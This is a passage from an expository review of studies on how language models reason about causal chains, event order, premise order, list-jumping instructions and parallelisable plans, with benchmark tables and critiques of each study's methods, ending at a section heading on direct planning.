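Yamin and colleagues also built stories with forks, where one event causes several others, and colliders, where several events cause the same one. In their example, heavy rain causes both a power outage and flooded streets (a fork), which together cause a traffic jam (a collider). Models did somewhat worse on these stories than on chains, but telling a story backwards or contradicting general knowledge lowered their performance much more.

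This is less reassuring than it looks, because a reader can score 92% on the rain story without understanding it. The story has 12 possible questions, and only two are about an unlinked pair, the outage and the floods. A reader who assumes that earlier-mentioned events cause later ones will wrongly say that the outage caused the floods, but will get the other 11 questions right. Yamin and colleagues give one accuracy for all pairs together, so a model could have made this mistake regularly without losing many points.

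### Asking for the whole graph first

Models often did better when they wrote out the causes and effects of the whole story at once, which is the most useful result for anyone building an agent. Yamin and colleagues had the model write these as a graph, and a program then answered each question by following the arrows, without consulting the model again. On backward stories, this method was about 50% more accurate than GPT-4o's direct answers, and as accurate as it was on forward stories. On the conflict stories in CauseNet, answers from the graph were right 98.7% of the time for sentences written by GPT-4o and 93.2% for sentences from the web.

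The improvement disappeared on backward stories when the model answered the questions itself, given both the story and its own graph. GPT-4o's direct answers about these stories also often contradicted the graph it had extracted. Yamin and colleagues conjecture that drawing the graph forces the model to process the whole story, and that it returns to the shortcut when it receives the story again.

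Part of the improvement may have a simpler explanation. The CauseNet prompt listed the events and asked for a single chain containing all of them. This ruled out answering that two events were unrelated, as general knowledge would suggest in most conflict stories. Yamin and colleagues also told all the 2026 conflict stories forwards, so a model could have produced a perfect graph by copying the events in order of mention. The high scores on those stories therefore don't show that the model overcame its preconceptions by reading carefully. The students also knew that the answer was a chain, so they had the same help.

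The two versions of the study disagree on backward stories, which are the better test of the remedy. In 2024, graphs were no better than direct answers on the backward synthetic stories. On backward stories made from web sentences, graphs were right only 53% to 58% of the time, and direct answers were far better when there was no conflict (92.4%). In 2026, graphs worked about as well on backward stories as on forward ones. Both versions used GPT-4o for the CauseNet stories, so a newer model family doesn't explain the change in those results.

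The graph also did not significantly improve performance on CauseNet stories with forks and colliders. This matters for planning because real tasks are rarely chains. In the server migration, for example, the import is a collider because it needs both the export and the new server.

How well models extract causes also depends on how clearly the text states them. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2026) tested models on academic writing, which states some causal links much less explicitly than others. The best model had an average F1 of only 0.535.

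### Event order in longer stories

Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026) tested models on time instead of cause in *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They wrote 360 English passages with 8 to 78 events each, most of them personal stories set in Bangladesh. Models had to classify the time relation between every pair of events, using the 13 relations that James Allen defined for time intervals in 1983. One interval can come before another, meet it (end exactly when the other starts), overlap it, start with it, fall within it or finish with it. Each of these six relations has a converse, and in the thirteenth, the two intervals coincide.

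The study used five inexpensive models, including recent ones such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-Luna, and the run cost less than $9. Each model had to write one large table per passage. Many rows had a symbol too many or too few, and the main scoring method discarded them. DeepSeek, the best of the five, gave usable answers for 60% of the pairs. It was correct on 75% of those, compared with 59% for always answering "before" on the same pairs.

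In about 24% of the pairs where one event happened before the other, the text described the later event first, as in a flashback. Every model with a meaningful number of usable answers did worse on these pairs. With missing answers counted as wrong, DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 54% to 42% and GPT-6-Luna's from 44% to 28%.

Sakhawat and colleagues also checked whether wrong answers matched the order of telling, which the causal study did not do. When DeepSeek, GPT-6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite gave a wrong answer about a reversed pair, it matched that order about three quarters of the time. For Qwen3.7-Flash the figure was 47%, so the order of telling explains its errors less well.

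The prompt included a numbered list of the events, so the models could have copied the order of the list instead of the order of the story. The two orders agreed for 93% of pairs, but the other 7% make it possible to tell their effects apart. DeepSeek was right on 91% to 92% of its usable answers about before and after when at least one of the orders matched the true sequence, and on 74% when both were wrong. Gemini was right on 38% when only the list was wrong, and on 23% when both were. An agent that works from a to-do list may therefore be misled by the list even when the original message was clear.

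The models also had trouble with pairs of events that partly overlap in time. DeepSeek labelled 24% of these pairs "before", as if one event had finished by the time the other began. These pairs made up only 2.5% of the total, so the mistake hardly affects the overall scores.

#### Reading and combining

A model may answer wrongly about two distant events because it misreads how an event relates to its neighbours, or because it reads those relations correctly but fails to combine them. In this corpus, the relation between events in about 89% of the pairs in a typical passage follows from two other relations, just as the export has to come before the switch in the migration because the import comes between them.

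Sakhawat and colleagues looked for errors where the model had both necessary relations right and still got the third wrong. For events two or more sentences apart, these made up 4.4% of DeepSeek's errors and at most 2.8% of any other model's. Among correct answers, the necessary relations were available 66% to 78% of the time. The researchers conclude that models fail mostly at reading relations from the text.

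The conclusion is probably right, but the 4.4% figure overstates the evidence for it. Missing answers count as errors here, and when the scoring discards a whole row, it usually also discards the relations needed to work out the missing answer. Across all pairs, about 73% of DeepSeek's errors were missing answers. If that share also holds for distant pairs, and if every failure to combine relations was among the answers DeepSeek gave, such failures would be about 16% of the wrong answers it gave, still a minority. Sakhawat and colleagues have not yet measured how well human annotators agree on these passages, so some of the remaining mistakes may be disputed labels.

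DeepSeek's answers were almost free of contradictions, yet a quarter of them were wrong. This suggests that in planning, checking an agent's graph for contradictions will catch only some of its errors.

### From causes to preconditions

A cause in a story brings about its effect, whereas a precondition in a plan only makes a step possible. Exporting a database, for example, doesn't cause anyone to import it. The comparison is still useful because Yamin and colleagues required that each effect would not have happened without its cause, and because direct links form indirect ones in the same way in stories and plans.

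A bigger difference is that the stories state their links, while instructions like the migration message leave many to be inferred from general knowledge. Relying on general knowledge produced errors in the conflict stories, but it is mostly an advantage for familiar work. It probably also protects against misleading order, since GPT-4o did almost as well on stories told backwards when general knowledge gave the right answer. Moving a website is a common job, so an agent should cope fairly well even when the migration message begins with switching traffic.

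The risk is greater when an operator's system works in an unusual way. Suppose the instructions add: "Traffic can move to the new server only once the notice has gone out, because the notice contains customers' new passwords." This sentence mentions the switch first, and in most migrations the notice comes last, so both shortcuts put the two steps in the wrong order. GPT-4o did worst on stories with this combination. The mistake would also be hard to notice, because both commands would succeed but customers would be unable to log in.

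Neither study had a model carry out a task. An agent can inspect the system, see a command fail and try again, which a model answering questions about a story cannot do. But an agent that describes the dependencies correctly may not act on them. GPT-4o often gave answers that contradicted the graph it had drawn from the same story, and an agent could similarly depart from its own plan.

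## The same problem told in a different order or in different words

A logic puzzle allows a cleaner test than a recipe or a story, because an experimenter can shuffle its sentences without rewording them or changing the answer. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) used such puzzles in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* to measure how much sentence order affects a model's success.

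Each puzzle lists facts about Alice ("Alice is duve") and rules such as "If duve, then dax" or "If kere and riff, then tess". The model has to prove a conclusion, such as "Alice is wozz", and say which fact or rule it uses at each step. The nonsense words stop it from relying on general knowledge, as models did with the conflict stories. The conclusion always follows from the facts and rules, and an answer counts as correct only if every step of the proof is valid. A rule in these puzzles is a little like a step in a plan, since it can't be used until the facts or other rules have supplied its conditions.

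### Shuffling the rules

In the forward order, the rules appear in the sequence in which the proof uses them. Chen and colleagues compared other orders with this one using Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of items:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Tau is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and about 0 for unrelated orders. In the two versions of the migration message, ABCDEF and ECADBF, seven of the 15 pairs have switched, because E now comes before A, B, C and D, C comes before A and B, and D comes before B. The other eight are unchanged, so τ = (8 − 7)/15, or about 0.07. By this measure the two orders are almost unrelated, although both messages describe the same job.

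Tau doesn't account for dependencies. CADEBF is a valid ordering of the migration, yet its tau with ABCDEF is only 0.47. Tau has the same limitation when applied to the puzzles. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a proof can use "If ore, then shole" and "If whiss, then hev" in either order, so a list with a lower tau may still work well in places.

The table shows how often four models found a valid proof when it needed 12 rules and the list contained no others.

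| Model | τ = 1 (forward) | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0 | τ = −0.5 | τ = −1 (backward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.5% | 76.0% | 82.0% | 84.5% | 84.0% |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0% | 74.5% | 65.5% | 59.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

These models date from 2023 and are long outdated. All four did best with the forward order. The effect of order grew with the length of the proof, and with only four rules GPT-4 Turbo scored about 99% in any order. PaLM got steadily worse as the list moved away from the forward order, but GPT-4 Turbo did worst on the mildest shuffle and fairly well on a complete reversal. A reversed list is still orderly, so a reader can start from the conclusion, ask what it needs, and often find the answer in the next rule down.

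Chen and colleagues also added rules that the proof didn't need, and report that these increased the effect of order. With 12 needed rules, GPT-4 Turbo scored 16 percentage points lower on shuffled lists than on forward ones when there were no irrelevant rules, 23 points lower with five and 18 points lower with ten. The gap was smaller with ten than with five because the forward score had dropped to 57.5%. As a share of the forward score, shuffling lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score by 16%, 29% and 30% with zero, five and ten irrelevant rules, and PaLM's by 24%, 40% and 50%.

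The order of the needed rules affected PaLM's score much more than their position in the prompt. When Chen and colleagues moved eight needed rules to the beginning, middle or end of a longer list, the score changed by at most one point, whereas shuffling those rules lowered it by more than 20 points.

In other kinds of logic problem, the forward order is not always best. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) found that order affected reasoning models in every family of problems it tested, but shuffling helped in one family, apparently because the original order grouped related clauses into misleading runs. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025), reversing the premises made most models less likely to commit fallacies common in people. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025),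 a change of order that helped several models on one type of inference made GPT-4 Turbo worse.

### Arithmetic with the sentences moved

Chen and colleagues then reordered 220 arithmetic problems. In one, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills and loses ten bills on the way home. He spends half of the remaining bills, triples his money and changes it all into $5 bills. The reordered version only moves the loss to the end: "He lost 10 bills while getting home."

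All four models solved the original and failed the reordered version. In the wrong answer that Chen and colleagues print, the model follows the sentences from top to bottom, reaches 300 five-dollar bills, subtracts the ten lost bills and gets 290. But the bills Thomas lost were $20 bills, and he lost them before he spent anything. He had 40 left and spent 20 of them. The remaining 20 were worth $400, which tripled to $1,200, or 240 five-dollar bills.

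Across all the problems, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 67.3% to 51.8%. The other two models lost 7 and 11 points. These figures probably overstate how much an ordinary retelling lowers accuracy. To save work, Chen and colleagues had a program try different orders until one made a model fail, and used that order if it left the correct answer unchanged. The test shows that some orders make models fail, but it doesn't measure how often a person would write one.

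### Telling a problem in the order of its solution

Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite change in *The Curse of Verbalization*. They examined whether a problem becomes easier when its information appears in the order the solution uses it.

They began with Befunge, a programming language in which arrows set the direction in which the code is read. A program normally runs from left to right, but the symbol "<" makes it run from right to left. There is little Befunge on the internet, so a model can't rely much on memory. GPT-4o had to predict what short one-line programs would print, with 200 programs for each pattern of movement. It did best on programs that ran only to the right, and much worse on those that ran from the right-hand end or changed direction several times.

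GPT-4o did worse on the programs that run to the left, even though their output was easier to spell, so trouble with spelling backwards doesn't explain the difference. Befunge prints the last stored character first, so a program that runs to the right turns "foo" into "oof", while one that runs to the left prints the first letters of "bar" in their normal order.

Zhou and colleagues then tested mathematics problems, from grade-school sums to the AIME, a difficult American competition. They chose problems that did not already follow the order of the solution. A model listed the conditions in the order the official solution used them, then rewrote the problem with the conditions in that order or in reverse. A problem counted as solved if most of 5 to 15 attempts were right. GPT-3.5 Turbo on both of two easier sets, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the AIME, did better on problems in solution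 order. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, the difference on this measure was marginal.

Putting the conditions in solution order helped more than reversing them hurt, and in two pairings the reversed problems were slightly easier than the originals. This suggests that rewriting itself helped, perhaps because it reduced each problem to the conditions that mattered. It is therefore fairer to compare the two rewritten versions with each other, and that comparison still favours solution order. But solution order also shows what to use first, and some of the improvement may come from that hint.

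#### A measure of flexibility

Zhou and colleagues believe that models learn from human text to mention things in the order they were given. To measure this, they generated meaningless problems that look like mathematics and use invented words such as "plumbus" and "fleeb". They gave 300 to each of 12 models and compared the order of the invented words in the problem with their order in the answer. They measured the difference as the edit distance (the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other) divided by the length of the longer sequence. A score of zero means the model kept exactly to the order of the problem.

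Flexibility scores ranged from 0.43 for Mixtral 8x7B to 0.79 for a large reasoning version of Qwen3. More flexible models also tended to rank higher on LMArena, a public leaderboard, with a correlation of 0.87 for coding and 0.85 for mathematics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception. It ranked 21st in coding while Llama 3.3 70B ranked 87th, but Claude's flexibility score was slightly lower.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because repetition also raises the score. If the problem mentions a, b and c, an answer that mentions them in reverse scores 2/3. An answer that mentions each three times in the original order (aaabbbccc) gets the same score, because turning abc into aaabbbccc takes six insertions, which are divided by a length of nine letters. Reasoning models write long answers and often return to the same term. Zhou and colleagues reply that dividing by length corrects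 for this, and that the correlation also holds among the reasoning models alone, though there are only a few of them. Leaving words out also raises the score, so a high score may reflect a long or selective answer as much as a tendency to reorder.

### Following jumps through a list

Jaffe, Reicin and Choi (2026), in *RIFT*, tested whether models can take a list out of order when the instructions explicitly require it. They gave six open models numbered lists of 10 to 300 *Jeopardy!* quiz questions. Each question ended with a direction such as "Now Answer Question Number 3". In sequential prompts, the direction always led to the next question. In jumping prompts, it skipped ahead, returning to the top when the list ran out. The model had to give its answers in a single list, in the order it visited the questions. For comparison, they also asked each question on its own.

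| Model | Single questions | Sequential | Jumping |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.3% | 17.8% | 4.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.8% | 55.1% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning | 67.1% | 34.4% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3 4B, standard | 55.7% | 27.2% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning | 80.5% | 51.9% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, standard | 75.3% | 40.0% | 2.4% |

Jaffe and colleagues report a drop of "up to 72%", which is the difference in percentage points between single questions and jumping prompts. Much of that drop comes from the length of the list, since the models also did badly on sequential prompts. A better measure of the effect of jumping is the drop from sequential to jumping prompts, which is 13 to 43 points.

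Depending on the model, 33% to 60% of the wrong answers were correct answers to a different question in the prompt. These are ordering errors, but they may not be independent, because a model that skips one question and answers the rest correctly puts every later answer in the wrong place. Jaffe and colleagues saw such slips in sequential prompts too.

A model that ignored the jumps and answered from top to bottom would usually have only the first answer, or a handful, in the right place. With an average of 155 questions, one right answer is a score of about 0.6%. The two standard Qwen models had median scores of 0.7% and 1.0% on jumping prompts, which could result from answering from top to bottom or from getting lost after the first question. Jaffe and colleagues say that models without reasoning training mostly failed to follow the jumps at all, while reasoning models tended to go in circles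 or stop early, wrongly treating the task as finished.

Reicin's thesis *Stress Testing Instruction Following in Large Language Models* (2026) extends this work and tests more structured prompts. With these, the share of questions that models attempted in jumping prompts rose from 21% to about 90%, but their accuracy rose only from about 2% to 22%, so getting a model to finish a list evidently does not make it follow the right path.

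The quiz questions don't depend on one another, so RIFT tests whether a model follows a stated order, not whether it can find a dependency. It is also harder than most agent work, because an agent that makes one tool call at a time can look up what it has already done, while these models had to keep track of a long route and print only the answers.

Many instructions, such as a list of requirements for a single piece of writing, have no sequence. *Order Matters*, a study of such lists, found that models do better when the hardest requirements come first. But *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) shuffled lists of 2 to 12 requirements and found that a requirement's position explained less than 0.1% of the variation in whether models met it. Both results can be right, because the position of a single requirement may not matter on average even if some arrangements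 of the whole list work better than others.

### Changing the words

Small changes in wording can affect accuracy more than a new order. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models a shuffled list of comparisons such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked about the two people at the ends of the line. Shuffling the list again changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Rewording the comparisons ("Bob is behind Amy") lowered accuracy by a further 9 points for GPT-4.1 and a further 11 for GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning. The small effect of reshuffling doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues, because neither the original list nor the reshuffled one followed the line from front to back.

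The rewording also changes which name comes first in the sentence. A model that simply placed the first person mentioned in front would get the reworded comparisons backwards. The models' accuracy fell far too little for this to have been their main method.

Word choice also affected accuracy. When Jiang and Zhai described the same lines of people with "left" and "right", GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 93% to 71%, and it answered "yes" to 78% of the questions although "yes" was correct for half. In this left/right version, rewording some of the comparisons raised its accuracy to 84%. This is a framing effect, a change in the answers caused by wording that leaves the task unchanged, but it depends on the particular words and isn't evidence of a fixed belief about order. The effect also shrank with longer reasoning. At medium or high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 made almost no mistakes on lines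 of up to 1,024 people.

### Changing the layout of a plan

Agents often work from a written plan, and a numbered list may suggest a stricter order than a paragraph or a checklist. In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026) compared four plan layouts in a system called PlanAhead: the usual numbered list of subgoals, a narrative paragraph, pseudocode (instructions laid out like a computer program), and a checklist of conditions to meet, which the prompt described as unordered.

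Zambrano and colleagues had one model write a plan from the goal and a screenshot, then had the same model or another carry it out in a web browser. They tested all nine pairings of three models, with five attempts at each of 158 tasks from WebArena, a collection of simulated websites. They chose these tasks because agents without a plan had failed all 25 attempts at each.

Averaged over the nine pairings, agents succeeded in 3.5% of attempts with a narrative, 2.8% with a checklist, 2.7% with a numbered list and 2.5% with pseudocode. The best layout depended on the model. When carrying out the plans, Qwen 2.5-VL solved more tasks with checklists than with numbered lists, while GPT-4.1 mini solved fewer. Most of the confidence intervals overlap, so these differences may be due to chance.

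On average, the checklist didn't hurt the agents, which suggests they didn't need a numbered sequence. But there were so few successes that a moderate effect would be hard to see. The planner also wrote a new plan for each layout, so the plans differed in content and level of detail as well as layout.

The planner's prompt includes an example checklist for signing up to a newsletter. Its second item is that the "Subscribe" button has been clicked, and its last is that the box for accepting the terms is checked. An agent that followed the items in order would click the button too soon, before accepting the terms. Zambrano and colleagues measured whether agents succeeded, not whether they followed the listed order.

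None of these studies isolates the effect of words such as "first" and "then" in an agent's instructions, or compares a numbered list with a paragraph that has the same content. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) kept the content fixed while changing labels between letters, numbers and Roman numerals, but it labeled multiple-choice options, which aren't carried out in order. A direct test could give an agent the migration message as a numbered list, as bullet points and as a paragraph, with and without "then", and record whether it starts the export and the server build at the same time.

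### Why order might matter

Chen and colleagues mention two possible causes, the way models generate text and the text they were trained on. The first is that a language model works from left to right. When it reads "If tess, then fum" before any rule that leads to tess, it can't yet connect the two rules and has to return to the first one later. If this is the cause, a list should get harder the further it departs from the forward order, with the reversed list hardest, and every left-to-right model should show the same pattern. PaLM's results fit this prediction, but GPT-4 Turbo's don't.

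*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) also suggests that reading out of order is not the main obstacle. The experimenters shuffled the lines of finished reasoning about 2025 AIME problems and had models extract the answers. OLMo 3.1 32B still got 78% right, and a version without instruction training did equally well. With random words in place of the reasoning, models got at most 2.7%, so they were using the text. But extracting an answer from finished reasoning is easier than working it out, and left-to-right generation could still make working it out harder.

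The second explanation is that human writing mostly presents information in the order a reader will use it, and models learn to expect this. If so, models should do best with the orders that are common in writing, and models trained on different text should have different preferences. GPT-4 Turbo's results fit this explanation better, because proofs are often presented by working back from the conclusion. The conflicting effects of order in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* fit it too, since all those models generate text from left to right, so that can't explain why they differ. But none of these experiments involved training a model from scratch on text in another order, and Zhou and colleagues got mixed results when they trained existing models further on reordered problems.

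A simpler possibility is that a jumbled list takes more searching. If so, the harm from reordering should grow with the length of the list and the number of irrelevant rules, as Chen and colleagues found, and a neatly reversed list should do less harm than a random one. This explanation would apply to any reader, and it doesn't require the model to infer anything from the order.

### Harder to read, or misread

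A model may do worse on a reordered problem simply because the text is harder to process, or because it treats the order of telling as the order of events or the order of dependencies. Accuracy doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so most of the results above, including those on Befunge and the rewritten mathematics problems, support only the claim that out-of-order text is harder.

The wrong answers are more informative. If the text is merely hard, a model should make many kinds of mistakes or give up. GPT-3.5 Turbo often gave up on the shuffled 12-rule puzzles, wrongly answering that about half of the conclusions could not be proved, compared with a quarter in the forward order. A model that mistakes the order of telling for the problem's structure should make the mistakes that this order suggests, such as the answer of 290 bills.

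Chen and colleagues found both kinds of mistake. GPT-4 Turbo failed only about 20 arithmetic problems in the new order that it had solved in the original, and they attributed 45% of these failures, or about nine, to ignoring the order of events. In the rule puzzles, models tended to use the rules in the order listed, and when the next rule wasn't usable yet, they sometimes invented the missing fact. Invented facts invalidated 1.5% of GPT-4 Turbo's proofs in the forward order and 10% to 12.5% in the others. For PaLM, the figure rose from 8.5% to as much as 30%. A model that invents a fact so that it can apply the next rule is treating the listed order as the order in which the rules must be applied. That comes close to a mistaken belief about dependency, although the models may only have been trying to finish the proof.

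The standard models' failure to follow the jumps in RIFT also looks like a preference for listed order. It doesn't show what they believed about dependencies, because the questions had none. The flexibility scores don't show this either, since a model can discuss things in the order given without thinking that one depends on another.

Some evidence suggests that a model can keep track of the order of telling and still reason well. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, gave 16 small models lists of values such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2, in 50 different orders, and asked for results such as G(F(3)). The more accurate models tended to represent the orders more distinctly in their internal activity, with rank correlations of 0.62 to 0.86. This is only a correlation, and for the longest chains it was inconclusive once Tao allowed for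 model size.

The two problems would lead an agent to make different mistakes. Given the version of the migration message that begins with switching traffic, an agent that merely found it hard to follow might forget the notice one time and skip the import another. An agent that took the order of telling for the order of doing would switch the traffic first nearly every time. Rewriting the message in a workable order should help both agents, so an improvement wouldn't show which problem an agent had. Telling the agents that the order of the sentences means nothing should mainly help the second.

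## Planning tasks whose steps can run in parallel

Reading a list of steps as a chain wastes time when some steps could overlap. In the server migration, running the steps one after another takes 125 minutes, but the critical path takes only 75.

The critical path is the longest path through the dependency graph, and a program can find it quickly even for large tasks. Its length is the shortest possible finishing time only if there are enough people and tools to run every step as soon as it is ready. If the steps have to share a few workers or machines, finding the shortest schedule is generally NP-hard.

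### Asking for the shortest time

In *Graph-enhanced Large Language Models in Asynchronous Plan Reasoning*, Lin, La Malfa and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can work out this shortest time. Their AsyncHow benchmark has about 1,600 everyday tasks. Roughly 600 came from ProScript, an older collection for which people had drawn the dependencies, and 1,000 from the website wikiHow. For the wikiHow tasks, GPT-3.5 estimated how long each step takes and GPT-4 worked out which steps depend on which. Lin and colleagues shuffled the steps before giving them to GPT-4 so that the original order couldn't influence its answer, and kept a task only if at least four of five attempts agreed.

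One task is to make calzones by preheating the oven (10 minutes), rolling out the dough (10), adding the filling (15), folding the dough (5) and baking (25). The prompt also includes every dependency, in sentences such as "Step 1 must precede step 5", and an instruction to assume unlimited resources. The oven can heat up while the cook prepares the dough, so the right answer is 55 minutes. A model that assumed each step had to wait for the one before it would answer 65, and one that assumed all the steps could run at once would answer 25. A wrong answer can therefore indicate what kind of mistake the model made, but Lin and colleagues mostly report only how many answers were right.

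| Model | Question only | With worked examples and reasoning | Graph supplied | Model writes the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 13.0% | 65.7% | 73.0% | 77.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.9% | 22.6% | 29.0% | 35.5% |
| Command | 7.8% | 7.8% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.9% | 7.6% | 10.1% | 6.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8% | 14.9% | 16.1% | 14.6% |

The last two columns show a method that Lin and colleagues call Plan Like a Graph. The prompt either includes the dependency graph, as a list of the steps that directly follow each step, or shows the model how to write such a list itself before calculating. Both versions also include worked examples. The prompt already states every dependency in words, but the graph still helped GPT-4. GPT-4 did even better with its own graph than with a correct one supplied by a program. Lin and colleagues suggest that the supplied graph was easy to overlook in the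 middle of the prompt, while the model's own graph came just before the calculation.

Accuracy fell as the number of steps and arrows grew, with or without a graph. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also did worse on tasks that mixed sequential and parallel steps than on purely sequential or purely parallel tasks of similar length. Purely sequential tasks only require adding up the durations, and purely parallel ones only require finding the longest.

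Lin and colleagues describe two common mistakes on easy tasks. One was converting units incorrectly, as when a model turned 3 weeks and 1 hour into 5,041 hours, which is 30 weeks and 1 hour. The other was failing to overlap steps. In their example, step 3 could run alongside steps 1 and 2, but the model ran steps 1 and 3 together and made step 2 wait for both. The order of telling can't explain this false dependency of step 2 on step 3, because step 3 comes later in the list.

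Accuracy also varied across the ten ways Lin and colleagues tried of wording the dependencies. Shorter and more natural phrasing, such as "step 1 must precede step 2 and 3" instead of two separate sentences, tended to lower accuracy.

### Cooking in a simulated kitchen

In AsyncHow, the model only calculates a time. In *ROBOTOUILLE* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Leong and colleagues, 2025), models control a cook in a simulated kitchen. In 100 synchronous tasks, the agent only has to cut and assemble ingredients, because any that need cooking are already cooked. In 100 asynchronous tasks, it also has to grill, fry or boil things, and can do other work while it waits.

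The best agent used GPT-4o to reason about and take one action at a time, seeing each result before choosing the next action. It solved 47% of the synchronous tasks and 11% of the asynchronous ones. When GPT-4o had to write the whole plan in advance without reasoning, it solved 4% and 1%.

Some of the agent's problems were what we would expect if it treated the steps as a chain, with each depending on the one before. It sometimes stood idle while food cooked, and only one of its 11 successful asynchronous runs used the fewest possible steps, compared with over half of its synchronous successes. Waiting could also make a run fail, because a run counted as a success only if it reached the goal within 1.5 times the minimum number of steps. The agent succeeded in 16% of the asynchronous runs in which it prioritized the slow subtasks, and in 6% of the others.

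The drop from 47% to 11% still doesn't measure false dependencies. The asynchronous tasks were longer, needing 19 to 82 steps instead of 10 to 63, and used more equipment. Breaking the rule that a station can hold only one item was the main problem in 53% of the asynchronous failures and 25% of the synchronous ones. For example, the agent would try to use a stove that already had something on it. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues explained the rules more fully on three of the tasks, these failures fell from eight to four, but failures from misreading the state of the kitchen rose from five to seven, because the agent assumed that any meat on a stove was already cooked.

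The agent also received a goal, such as "Make lettuce cheese sandwich on table", instead of a list of steps, so it had no listed order to mistake for dependencies between steps.

### Starting too early

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Haste Makes Waste*, did give their agents lists. In their benchmark, Recipe2Plan, an agent has to cook two recipes at once as quickly as possible, with 65 pairings drawn from 29 recipes. Each recipe lists its steps in a line, with durations, but doesn't state which steps depend on which. Some steps also have a time limit and must start soon after an earlier one, like the stages of brewing coffee. An ordinary dependency sets only the earliest time at which step y can start after step x, while a limit of d minutes also sets the latest:

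finish(x) ≤ start(y) ≤ finish(x) + d

The migration would have a similar limit if customers kept changing their records, because an export made too early would be out of date by the time it was imported.

GPT-4o completed 90.8% of the pairings when Wu and colleagues left out the time limits, and 21.5% when they included them. The second figure probably exaggerates how hard ordinary cooking is, since Wu and colleagues chose pairings in which the limits interfered with an efficient plan. In one failed run, GPT-4o started heating the oil at the beginning so that it could do other things meanwhile. It hadn't prepared the ingredients, so the oil stayed on the heat long enough to risk a fire.

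This is nearly the opposite of assuming that each step in a list depends on the one before it. An agent that cooked the first recipe from top to bottom and then the second would save no time, but it would probably satisfy every dependency and time limit. The success rate measures only whether the agent finishes both recipes, so GPT-4o might well have succeeded more often by following the listed order. When Wu and colleagues gave it the correct constraints and told it to focus on finishing rather than on speed, its success rate rose from 27.7% to 49.2%.

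Supplying the correct constraints raised GPT-4o's success rate only from 21.5% to 27.7%, so not knowing the dependencies was only a small part of the problem. Even with those constraints in the prompt, the most common invalid action was starting a step before finishing the steps it depended on. The models' reasoning showed that they broke dependencies while trying to overlap more work. Listing the steps that were possible at each moment helped GPT-4o choose valid actions but hardly raised its success rate, because a step that is possible now can still make a later time limit impossible to meet.

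### Plans of up to 100 steps

AsyncHow is now nearly solved. In *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), four newer models gave the right time for an average of 94.4% of 320 AsyncHow tasks, without worked examples. The prompt made the models write out all the dependencies, much as Lin and colleagues' best method did, so the improvement isn't due to the models alone.

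Zhang and colleagues therefore built a larger test, AsyncPlan-XXL, with 600 tasks of 5 to 100 steps. A program generated random dependency graphs, and Gemini 3 Flash turned each graph into an everyday task by giving every step a name and a duration. The prompt again states each dependency.

Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of planning with a model. In direct planning, the model lists the steps, durations and dependencies and calculates the finishing time itself. In the other method, the model writes the same information as a formal scheduling problem, and a program called CP-SAT calculates the finishing time from the declared dependencies, as other such schedulers do. An answer counts as correct only if both the plan and the finishing time are right.

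| Model | Direct, 5 steps | Direct, 20 steps | Direct, 50 steps | Direct, 100 steps | With solver, 100 steps | With solver, all sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94% | 18% | 0% | 0% | 94% | 98% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96% | 94% | 8% | 0% | 41% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 96% | 68% | 0% | 0% | 96% | 97% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 98% | 100% | 68% | 20% | 100% | 96% |
| Average | 96% | 70% | 19% | 5% | 83% | 94% |

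All four models are small or fast, so the strongest current models can probably plan further ahead without a solver. But the comparison between the two methods doesn't depend on using the best model, because both require the model to read the same text and extract the same dependencies. The main difference is whether the model or a solver does the calculation.

The choice of formal language also mattered. The average was only 5% with PDDL2.1, an established language for describing planning problems. Expressing a single dependency in PDDL2.1 requires several matching entries, such as a marker that one step sets when it finishes and a condition in the next step that checks for it. On 250 of the tasks, Zhang and colleagues had the models first write a plain list of steps, durations and dependencies, which a program then translated into PDDL. Accuracy rose from 0.1% to 79.3%, so the models could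 evidently identify most of the dependencies that they had failed to express in PDDL.

#### What went wrong in direct planning

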